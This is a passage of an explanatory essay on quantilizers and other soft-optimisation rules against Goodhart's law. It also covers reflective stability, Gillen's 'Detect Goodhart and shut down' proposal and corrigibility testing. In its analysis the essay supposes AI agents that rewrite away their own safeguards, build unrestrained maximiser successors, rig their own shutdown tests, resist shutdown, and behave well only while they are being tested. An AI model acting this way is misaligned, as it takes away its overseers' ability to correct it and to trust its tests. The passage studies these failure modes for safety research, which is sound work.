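If φ assigns probabilities to a few discrete values instead of densities, C can be zero. Suppose it is, and B is 0.1 nats. With q = 0.1, the average surprise could be as high as 1 nat, the surprise of seeing an event that had a 37 per cent probability. With q = 0.01, it could be 10 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, so the test on normal policies would rule out very little.

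The agent collects every utility function that satisfies the loosened bound, and calls this set G(p). It then chooses

p = argmax_p min over V in G(p) of E[V(π)], for π drawn from p.

Optimising harder makes q smaller, which lets more utility functions into the set and lowers the worst case. The agent stops when the gain from optimising harder no longer makes up for this drop. The rule is somewhat more pessimistic than necessary, because G(p) can include functions that the original test already ruled out.

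When the designers' information is a limit on the average distance between proxy and true utility, as in Taylor's version, the answer is always a quantilizer. With Gillen's limit on surprise it sometimes isn't, because the agent may discard the policies with the highest estimated value if those estimates are too uncertain. The following example uses separate values, with B at 0.02 nats:

| Share of γ | What φ says each policy is worth | Average |
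|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | 1 with probability 0.7, otherwise 0 | 0.70 |
| Next 9 per cent | 0.6 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0 | 0.59 |
| Remaining 90 per cent | 0.3 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0 | 0.30 |

The best quantilizer takes the top 10 per cent and can guarantee about 0.53. An agent that leaves out the top 1 per cent and picks from the next 9 per cent can guarantee about 0.57. The adversary can easily make the most promising policies worthless, since φ already gave that a 30 per cent chance. A reader pointed out that the answer is still always a rescaled part of γ, and Gillen agreed. In effect the agent quantilizes by each policy's worst-case value, but that value changes with the choice of p.

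Gillen also suggests training such an agent by maximising the average of log L(π) minus the KL divergence from γ. This is the penalised objective used for language models, with log L as the reward and β equal to 1. Setting L to 1 above some threshold of value and to nearly 0 below it gives approximately a quantilizer. Nobody had yet found a fast way to calculate the right L for a large model, and Gillen's results came from toy problems.

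### Would correct uncertainty make the rule unnecessary?

A Bayesian might object that an agent with correct beliefs about its proxy's errors needs neither a worst-case rule nor a limit on departure, because it can maximise expected utility. Suppose a website rates restaurants whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Nine times in ten it prints the true figure, and otherwise a fault makes it print a random number between 0 and 1,000. A naive diner picks the highest rating on a long list and gets a restaurant of average quality, about 5. A diner who knows about the fault picks the highest rating that is not above 10 and almost certainly gets a restaurant of quality close to 10.

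Gillen's team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a remote research programme, examined this objection and accepted it in principle. Even if the proxy is the true utility plus an error that averages zero, the highest-scoring action will tend to be worse than its score, because selecting for high scores also favours actions with large positive errors. But if an agent calculates the expected true utility given each score, and its beliefs are right, its chosen action will on average be as good as it expects. In one of the team's examples, where some actions had much noisier scores than others, the best choice was an action with a fairly modest score.

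Some people argue that fearing Goodhart's law is a sign that we have left out information. If a robot thinks there is a 50.1 per cent chance that we want it to stand on the left and a 49.9 per cent chance that we want it on the right, the best it can do is go left and stay there. If that seems reckless, we must know something about our values that we haven't told the robot, for instance that a little of both would be much better than all of one.

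Getting the beliefs right is difficult. Suppose the diner wrongly believes that 1 per cent of restaurants have a quality anywhere between 0 and 1,000. This hardly affects the diner's judgement of a restaurant rated 9. But the diner now thinks a rating of 999 has about an 8 per cent chance of being genuine, and so expects a quality of about 92. The diner goes there and gets an average quality of 5. The small mistake was harmless for ordinary ratings, but it determines the choice when the diner looks for the highest rating.

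The camp team drew the same conclusion. An agent that maximises expected utility under approximate beliefs is maximising a proxy for the expected utility it would calculate under ideal beliefs, so Goodhart's law applies again, this time to the calculation itself. Giving the agent beliefs about its own errors probably won't help, since it should already have used whatever it knew. The team also noted that the best actions often lie far from the data, where the agent has to rely most on its prior.

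Abram Demski had made a similar case in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). A weighted average of several imperfect utility functions is also imperfect, and including the right function isn't enough to fix it. If the right function has a weight of 0.4, a plan that scores 1 on it and 0.3 on all the others totals 0.58. A plan that scores 0 on the right function and 1 on the others totals 0.6, so the agent picks that plan even though the right function rates it worthless. Without further assumptions, only a weight above one half guarantees that the right function has any effect on the choice. One reader replied that the losses would be limited if the agent knew that losing any key ingredient of value is disastrous. Demski agreed that this knowledge would help but doubted that it would solve the problem completely.

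Neth adds that obeying the axioms of decision theory gives no protection either, since an AI could obey them all and still kill everyone.

The reply to the Bayesian is convincing for an agent that searches very hard. It doesn't show that planning for the worst is the right alternative, and Gillen has said that the usual justification for worst-case planning is not fully satisfying. If designers knew how the errors and true values were distributed, they could work out the best action and always take it, instead of choosing at random. But small mistakes about those distributions can greatly change which action looks best. The worst-case rule has a practical advantage because designers can test its main assumption, which is about ordinary behaviour, while a prior has to be right about extremes that nobody has seen.

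### What the designers must supply

The rules derived here all have statement independence, but designers have to get each rule's reference distribution, proxy and limit on the proxy's error from somewhere else. The choice of reference distribution, γ, matters a great deal. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so counts as bizarre, which depends on γ.

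The limit on error is hard to obtain because measuring how far U is from V requires measuring V, at least on a sample of ordinary behaviour. Suppose the boiler's designers compare the AI's estimates with what families say about their evenings, and conclude that k is 0.1. They set q to 0.1 and expect a utility of at least 7.4. But if closing the vents does 100 units of harm through carbon monoxide that neither they nor the families know about, the true average error is 2 and the AI's expected utility is −11.6.

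Even an accurate limit holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. Gillen hopes an agent can learn when to be uncertain more easily than it can learn human values, because the rule might be as simple as "be less sure the further the world is from the training data". That rule would require a measure of distance between states of the world, and methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs often fail because they lack a good one.

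If the boiler's designers learned about carbon monoxide and measured again, they would find an average error of 2. Taylor's rule would then raise q to 0.4, even with the old proxy, and the AI would close the vents a quarter as often. But they can't use the rule to discover that their old measurement was wrong.

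## Whether an AI would keep such a preference as it changes itself

Every guarantee so far assumes that the agent keeps following its rule. An AI that wants diamonds has a reason to protect that goal, because a future self that wanted something else would make fewer diamonds. It has no such reason to protect a rule like "pick at random from the best tenth of familiar actions". Following the rule lowers the agent's expected utility, so an agent that can rewrite itself may do better by removing it. Researchers call an agent *reflectively stable* if it would not choose to change the way it makes decisions.

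### A quantilizer that builds a maximiser

With q at 0.1, the boiler AI turns the heating up full every time, and one time in five it also closes the vents. Its average proxy utility is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.4. A program that closed the vents every time would score 10. This problem is general, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. In *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, Appel states the proposition that, for an agent with a single utility function, a random mixture of options is optimal only if every option in it is optimal.

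A quantilizer only takes actions that occur under its reference distribution γ, so it won't necessarily replace itself. But suppose γ is based on what engineers did, and one in 100,000 of their actions was to install a program that maximises the proxy. That action ranks at the top by proxy score, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it about once in every 1,000 decisions. After a single installation, the new program can choose actions without the quantilizer's limits.

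Gillen conceded in the January 2023 post on soft optimisation that a quantilizer might create a maximiser when it modifies itself or builds a successor. Gillen's best guess at a fix was to add attainable utility preservation, which would penalise the agent for policies that gain much more power than one would expect of a quantilizer. This might work if the penalty also covers power that a successor gains. Otherwise the agent has a reason to build a successor without the penalty, as it does with its other restrictions.

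A reader replied that quantilizers can be reflectively stable, and that Alex Appel had work on the subject that would soon be public.

### An agent with a reason to stay random

In that work, which is now public, Appel's agent judges each option by its worst case over a set of utility functions, which Appel calls an *infrafunction*. Under this rule, a random mixture of options can score higher than any of them alone, as the coin toss did for the AI with the sealed box. If that AI replaced the coin toss with a fixed choice, it would make itself worse off by its own standard.

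The same is true of the boiler AI under Taylor's assumption that the proxy's average error is limited. With a limit of 0.1, the quantilizer guarantees 7.4. Closing the vents every night makes that action 50 times as likely as under γ, so an adversary can take away 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the guarantee falls to 5. An agent that judges itself by this guarantee therefore has no reason to become a maximiser.

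The best policy depends on how the designers measure the error. If they limit the average *squared* error, the best policy multiplies each action's probability by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 7, the factor for closing the vents (which scores 10) would be three times the factor for full heating (which scores 8). If they limit only the largest error, the best policy maximises over the actions that people take.

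Appel also proves that such an agent can learn from experience without wanting to rewrite itself. After each observation, the agent updates its set of utility functions by a rule which ensures that, judged from the start, optimising for the updated set does at least as well as switching to any other set or to a single function. Appel admits that, as in infra-Bayesianism, the update depends on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. Suppose the AI doesn't know whether the family cares more about comfort or bills, or whether the winter will be mild or hard. If its plan for a hard winter serves comfort very well, comfort is no longer the worst case overall, so in a mild winter it should concentrate on bills. Even in a mild winter, then, it has to keep track of what it would have done in a hard one.

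So a stable quantilizer is possible in theory. One commenter liked the idea but thought most of the difficulty remained in the limit on error. If that limit is true, even an ordinary quantilizer is safe, because any policy that builds a harmful optimiser must be very rare under γ. But a limit that is both true and tight is hard to get. Simple reference distributions don't clearly separate the policies that build optimisers from the rest, so those policies may make up most of the probability at the top of the ranking.

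The commenter's best guess was to draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar states and policies, and to assume worse outcomes beyond them. As a disturbing side effect, an agent that expects the worst from unfamiliar *worlds*, no matter who causes them, has a reason to stop people from making the world unfamiliar.

Another reader suggested basing γ on the actions of people working through a particular interface. This γ wouldn't include actions like "stop being a quantilizer", since people aren't quantilizers, but it might still include "build a new agent". The commenter thought that such a narrow reference would restrict the AI's abilities too much.

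### When the AI's own past becomes the reference

An agent can also keep its rule forever and still end up behaving very differently from how it started, if the reference distribution includes its own behaviour. Suppose the boiler AI has q = 0.5, and people close the vents on 2 per cent of cold nights. The table shows how often the AI closes the vents if its designers keep the original record, replace it each year with the AI's behaviour from the year before, or use half of each.

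| Year | Original record | AI's previous year | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| 3 | 4% | 16% | 8% |
| 4 | 4% | 32% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 64% | 12% |
| 6 | 4% | 100% | 14% |

In any year, the AI is at most twice as likely to take an action as that year's reference is. But each year it picks from the best half of what it did the year before, so after six years it does only what it ranks highest. If its own behaviour makes up only half of each record, the probability of its top-ranked action reaches 100 per cent in year 49. If its behaviour makes up a quarter, that probability levels off at 6 per cent. In general, it can level off below 100 per cent only if the AI's share of the record is smaller than q. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the probability eventually reaches 100 per cent even if the AI's behaviour makes up only 1 per cent of the record.

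The KL penalty's reference policy drifts in the same way if developers use each new policy as the reference for the next. If the reward stays the same, five rounds with β = 1 give the same result as one round with β = 0.2. The silent teacher in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues exploited a similar effect within one conversation.

In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen recalls with dismay that he once believed, and told an audience, that small amounts of fine-tuning would leave a language model close to a safe starting point. Those small amounts could add up and move the model far from it.

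A fixed reference doesn't drift, but it goes out of date. If the family replaces the boiler with a heat pump, the old record gives a probability of zero to every action that involves the heat pump, so the AI can't use it. The designers could update the record with new behaviour from humans only, but the AI's habits would still get into the record, because people who live with the AI adapt to it. They might leave the vents shut, for example, because the AI keeps shutting them.

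### What the AI takes "my actions" to mean

To follow either target, the AI needs some idea of what its actions are and what could go wrong, and these ideas are part of its theory of itself. Suppose the boiler AI, with q back at 0.1, learns that 1,000 copies of it run in 1,000 houses. If each copy makes its own decision, the cap allows the vents to close in about 200 houses on a cold night, compared with 20 when people were in charge. If the copies are one agent making one decision, the cap applies to the whole pattern of closures. People acting separately would almost never close the vents in 200 houses on the same night, and ten times that chance is still almost zero, so the cap forbids it. Neither description of the copies is a mistake, so whether the cap allows this behaviour depends on which one the AI uses.

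A worst case over utility functions is just as sensitive. If the AI takes up moral philosophy and adds a candidate to its set, that candidate may determine the minimum.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses the year Kwa spent on a small team at MIRI, which Gillen also joined. Kwa thought two recurring problems "killed a bunch of proposals": dealing with an AI that reflects on its own thinking, and making sure that a system's concepts keep the meaning its designers intended. In the worst case, a reflecting agent might rewrite all its concepts in a more efficient language, invent a branch of moral philosophy that changes its priorities, or fall under the control of one of its own parts. Kwa considered a full solution out of reach for now, though experiments might one day show that reflection takes a more manageable form.

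This is weak evidence about any particular target. Kwa doesn't list the proposals, and says he "wasn't super involved" in this part of the work. The team was also inexperienced and dropped many ideas simply because they were intractable or irrelevant. But the team was looking for a way to point an agent robustly at *something*, and kept finding these two obstacles in the proposals.

### A goal that includes its own test

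In a later proposal, *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Gillen (2025) tries to build the safeguard into the goal itself, so that the agent has a reason to keep it. Gillen starts from an analogy with overfitting, where a model does well on its training data in a way that fails on other data. Researchers catch overfitting by testing the model on data they held back, and Gillen similarly wants to hold back part of the goal.

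Most goals are too short to divide, so the designers first describe what they want in many overlapping ways. Suppose they want an exact copy of a strawberry, down to its cells. They can describe the result, the kind of plan they expect and the later consequences:

| | Given to the planner | Held back for checking |
|---|---|---|
| The result | How the copy looks, its chemistry in each tiny volume, and no difference to the world outside the room | The number, types and positions of the cells |
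| The plan | How much effort it takes and how normal it is | No tiny machines that can copy themselves |
| The consequences | How experiments on the two strawberries would compare | No effect on world population, energy use or nearby living things |

If a plan made for the first column also satisfies the second, it has passed a test it wasn't designed to pass. The designers must not keep rewording the goal until some plan passes, because that would amount to training on the test. More seriously, a clever planner may know about the test and look for ways around it.

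Gillen therefore moves the test inside the agent. Call the first column g. The agent's whole goal becomes "if g is correctly specified, pursue g; otherwise shut down". It then does the following:

1. It simulates a planner that wants only g and knows nothing about any test.
2. It checks the simulated planner's plan against the held-back column.
3. If the plan passes, the agent concludes that g is correctly specified and pursues it.
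4. If the plan fails, the agent shuts down.

The agent must treat "g is correctly specified" as a fact it can discover but not change, like a fact about the past. In case the designers get this wrong, Gillen suggests making shutdown worth more than success, so that an agent that rigs the test will make it fail and be shut down. One reader of *Detect Goodhart and shut down* joked that such an agent might make copies of itself to shut them down. Gillen says the scheme depends on keeping the simulated planner ignorant of the test, and considers this feasible because agents often simulate others, as when a chess program predicts its opponent's moves.

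The proposal still faces the ontology problem, and Gillen explicitly sets aside the question of how to express the descriptions in the AI's world model. The overlap between the descriptions might still help if an ontology shift spoils one and leaves the others intact, because a plan made for the spoiled description would probably fail the check. For instance, an AI that could no longer identify carbon might notice that its "diamonds" no longer scratch glass, but only if the description of scratching glass had survived the shift.

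### Would it block clever plans, or rig the test?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that people want AI to find surprising solutions, and that a clever solution differs from a loophole only in whether we like the result, not in the plan's structure. Gillen answered that a loophole exploits a difference between the stated goal and the real one, and that the held-back part can reveal this if it contains only things people actually want.

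Byrnes then distinguished two kinds of description. If designers add one only because they expect solutions to look that way, they rule out unexpected solutions. If they add one that is redundant as far as they can tell, they lose nothing. Holding back some of this second kind is better still, provided that a shutdown has consequences for whoever wrote the goal. He compared this with Richard Feynman's account of space shuttle software, in which a separate group tested the finished program and treated any error it found as very serious. Gillen agreed, and admitted that the post might contain too many descriptions of the first kind. In one of its examples, an AI fetches coffee under a held-back condition that it use the kettle in the kitchen, though few people would mind if it found a better way to boil water.

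The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, worried instead that an agent must have either false or inconsistent beliefs if it believes it can't influence the test (*All of EJT's Comments + Replies*). Gillen replied that the agent would know it could rig the test but wouldn't want to, just as you wouldn't tamper with a medical test whose result you need (*All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*).

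Thornley still objected that a useful agent must prefer some plans to others, say A+ to A. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can't also be indifferent between shutdown and both plans. So it either prefers A+ to shutdown, and may try to help A+ pass the test, or prefers shutdown to A, and may try to make A fail. Thornley added that the truth about the test is useful only to an agent that already wants what people really want. Gillen answered that the conditional goal makes the truth useful even if g is badly specified.

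Suppose there is an even chance that g is correctly specified. Pursuing g is worth 10 if it is and 0 if it isn't, while shutting down is worth 5 if g is badly specified and 0 otherwise. An agent that runs the test fairly expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If it rigs the test to pass, it always pursues g and expects only 5. So Gillen is right that an agent with complete preferences can have good reason to leave the test alone. But if the agent comes to understand "g is correctly specified" as "the test reported a pass", it will expect 10 from rigging the test. The safeguard lasts only as long as the agent's concept of "correctly specified" keeps its meaning, and Gillen acknowledges that specifying that concept in an advanced AI's world model could be very difficult.

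*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes removing agents' motive to resist shutdown by giving them incomplete preferences. Agents would be trained to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent prefers making five paperclips by Friday to making three by Friday, but has no preference between stopping on Friday and stopping on Sunday. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, and argues that it therefore won't resist shutdown and can still be useful.

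Vanessa Kosoy asked whether an agent with such preferences would pass them on to a new agent it built, and the researcher Max Harms argued that ordinary money-maximisers are easier to build. Quantilizers have the same problem. Thornley concedes that the preferences alone don't guarantee they will be passed on, but points out that an AI can copy itself perfectly by copying a list of numbers, while making an equally capable copy without this one trait would probably take new training. That is a good reply for an agent that wants more copies of itself, but an agent that wants a better successor would have to do new training anyway.

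### Whether testing can find the faults in time

Designers might hope to find such faults by trial and error. An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it, and Paul Christiano has argued that a roughly corrigible AI would help its overseers make it more corrigible. Gillen, who now disowns most of what he wrote about the difficulty of alignment before mid-2023, rejects this hope in a later essay, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*.

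Gillen compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship when you can test it only on a lake. The tests will reveal leaks and drag, which you can fix. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and once it passes every test on the lake, you can't find out whether it will survive by running more of them. You would need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. The storm stands for the AI's situation after it has helped to run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does.

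Gillen gives human examples of faults that would stay hidden until then. Someone might behave well by imagining what a mentor would say, but do this only on matters where the mentor knows more. As the person learns, those matters run out. Similarly, an AI that stayed close to human behaviour only where it trusted people's judgement above its own would pass every early test. Developers usually fix bad behaviour by training against examples of it, and they can't tell whether this removed the cause or just taught the AI to pass the tests. In another thread, Gillen compared the danger to a slightly faulty machine entering a new situation in which it relies on its broken parts.

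One proposed answer is to make the change slowly, testing and retraining the AI throughout. Gillen doubts that this would help much, because by then the AI may know when it is being tested. A reader asked why the AI couldn't notice its values starting to shift and warn people. People who lose their religion, for instance, often doubt it for years first. Gillen accepted that there could be such a period and that the analogy was decent, but thought many changes would be quicker, since a person who sees that a habit is pointless may stop endorsing it at once.

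Another reader thought that an AI that knows it is uncertain about people's interests will keep learning from correction. Gillen objected that it stops deferring once it has learned enough. The reader was content with that, since by then the AI should understand human values at least as well as the people correcting it. This is reasonable if the AI began with the right idea of what it was learning about, but early tests would miss a mistake in that idea.

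Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is much more hopeful about ordinary methods. In an exchange with Gillen about handing safety research over to AIs, he guessed that a huge amount of well-executed machine-learning research, once powerful AIs are available to experiment on, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. Gillen saw no reason to think that such research makes up most of the work. Neither has much data, and Gillen bases his own conclusion that the trial-and-error path is almost certain to fail on imagining faults that could pass every test and judging how plausible each one is. He admits that this method could mislead in either direction.

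For a quantilizer whose q depends on a measured limit on error, the lake corresponds to the ordinary behaviour on which designers measured that limit. Gillen thinks engineers could make progress if they could read an AI's beliefs and desires and knew how much evidence it would need before replacing a part of itself. In a quantilizer, the parts to watch would be γ, q and whatever the AI uses to decide what counts as one action.
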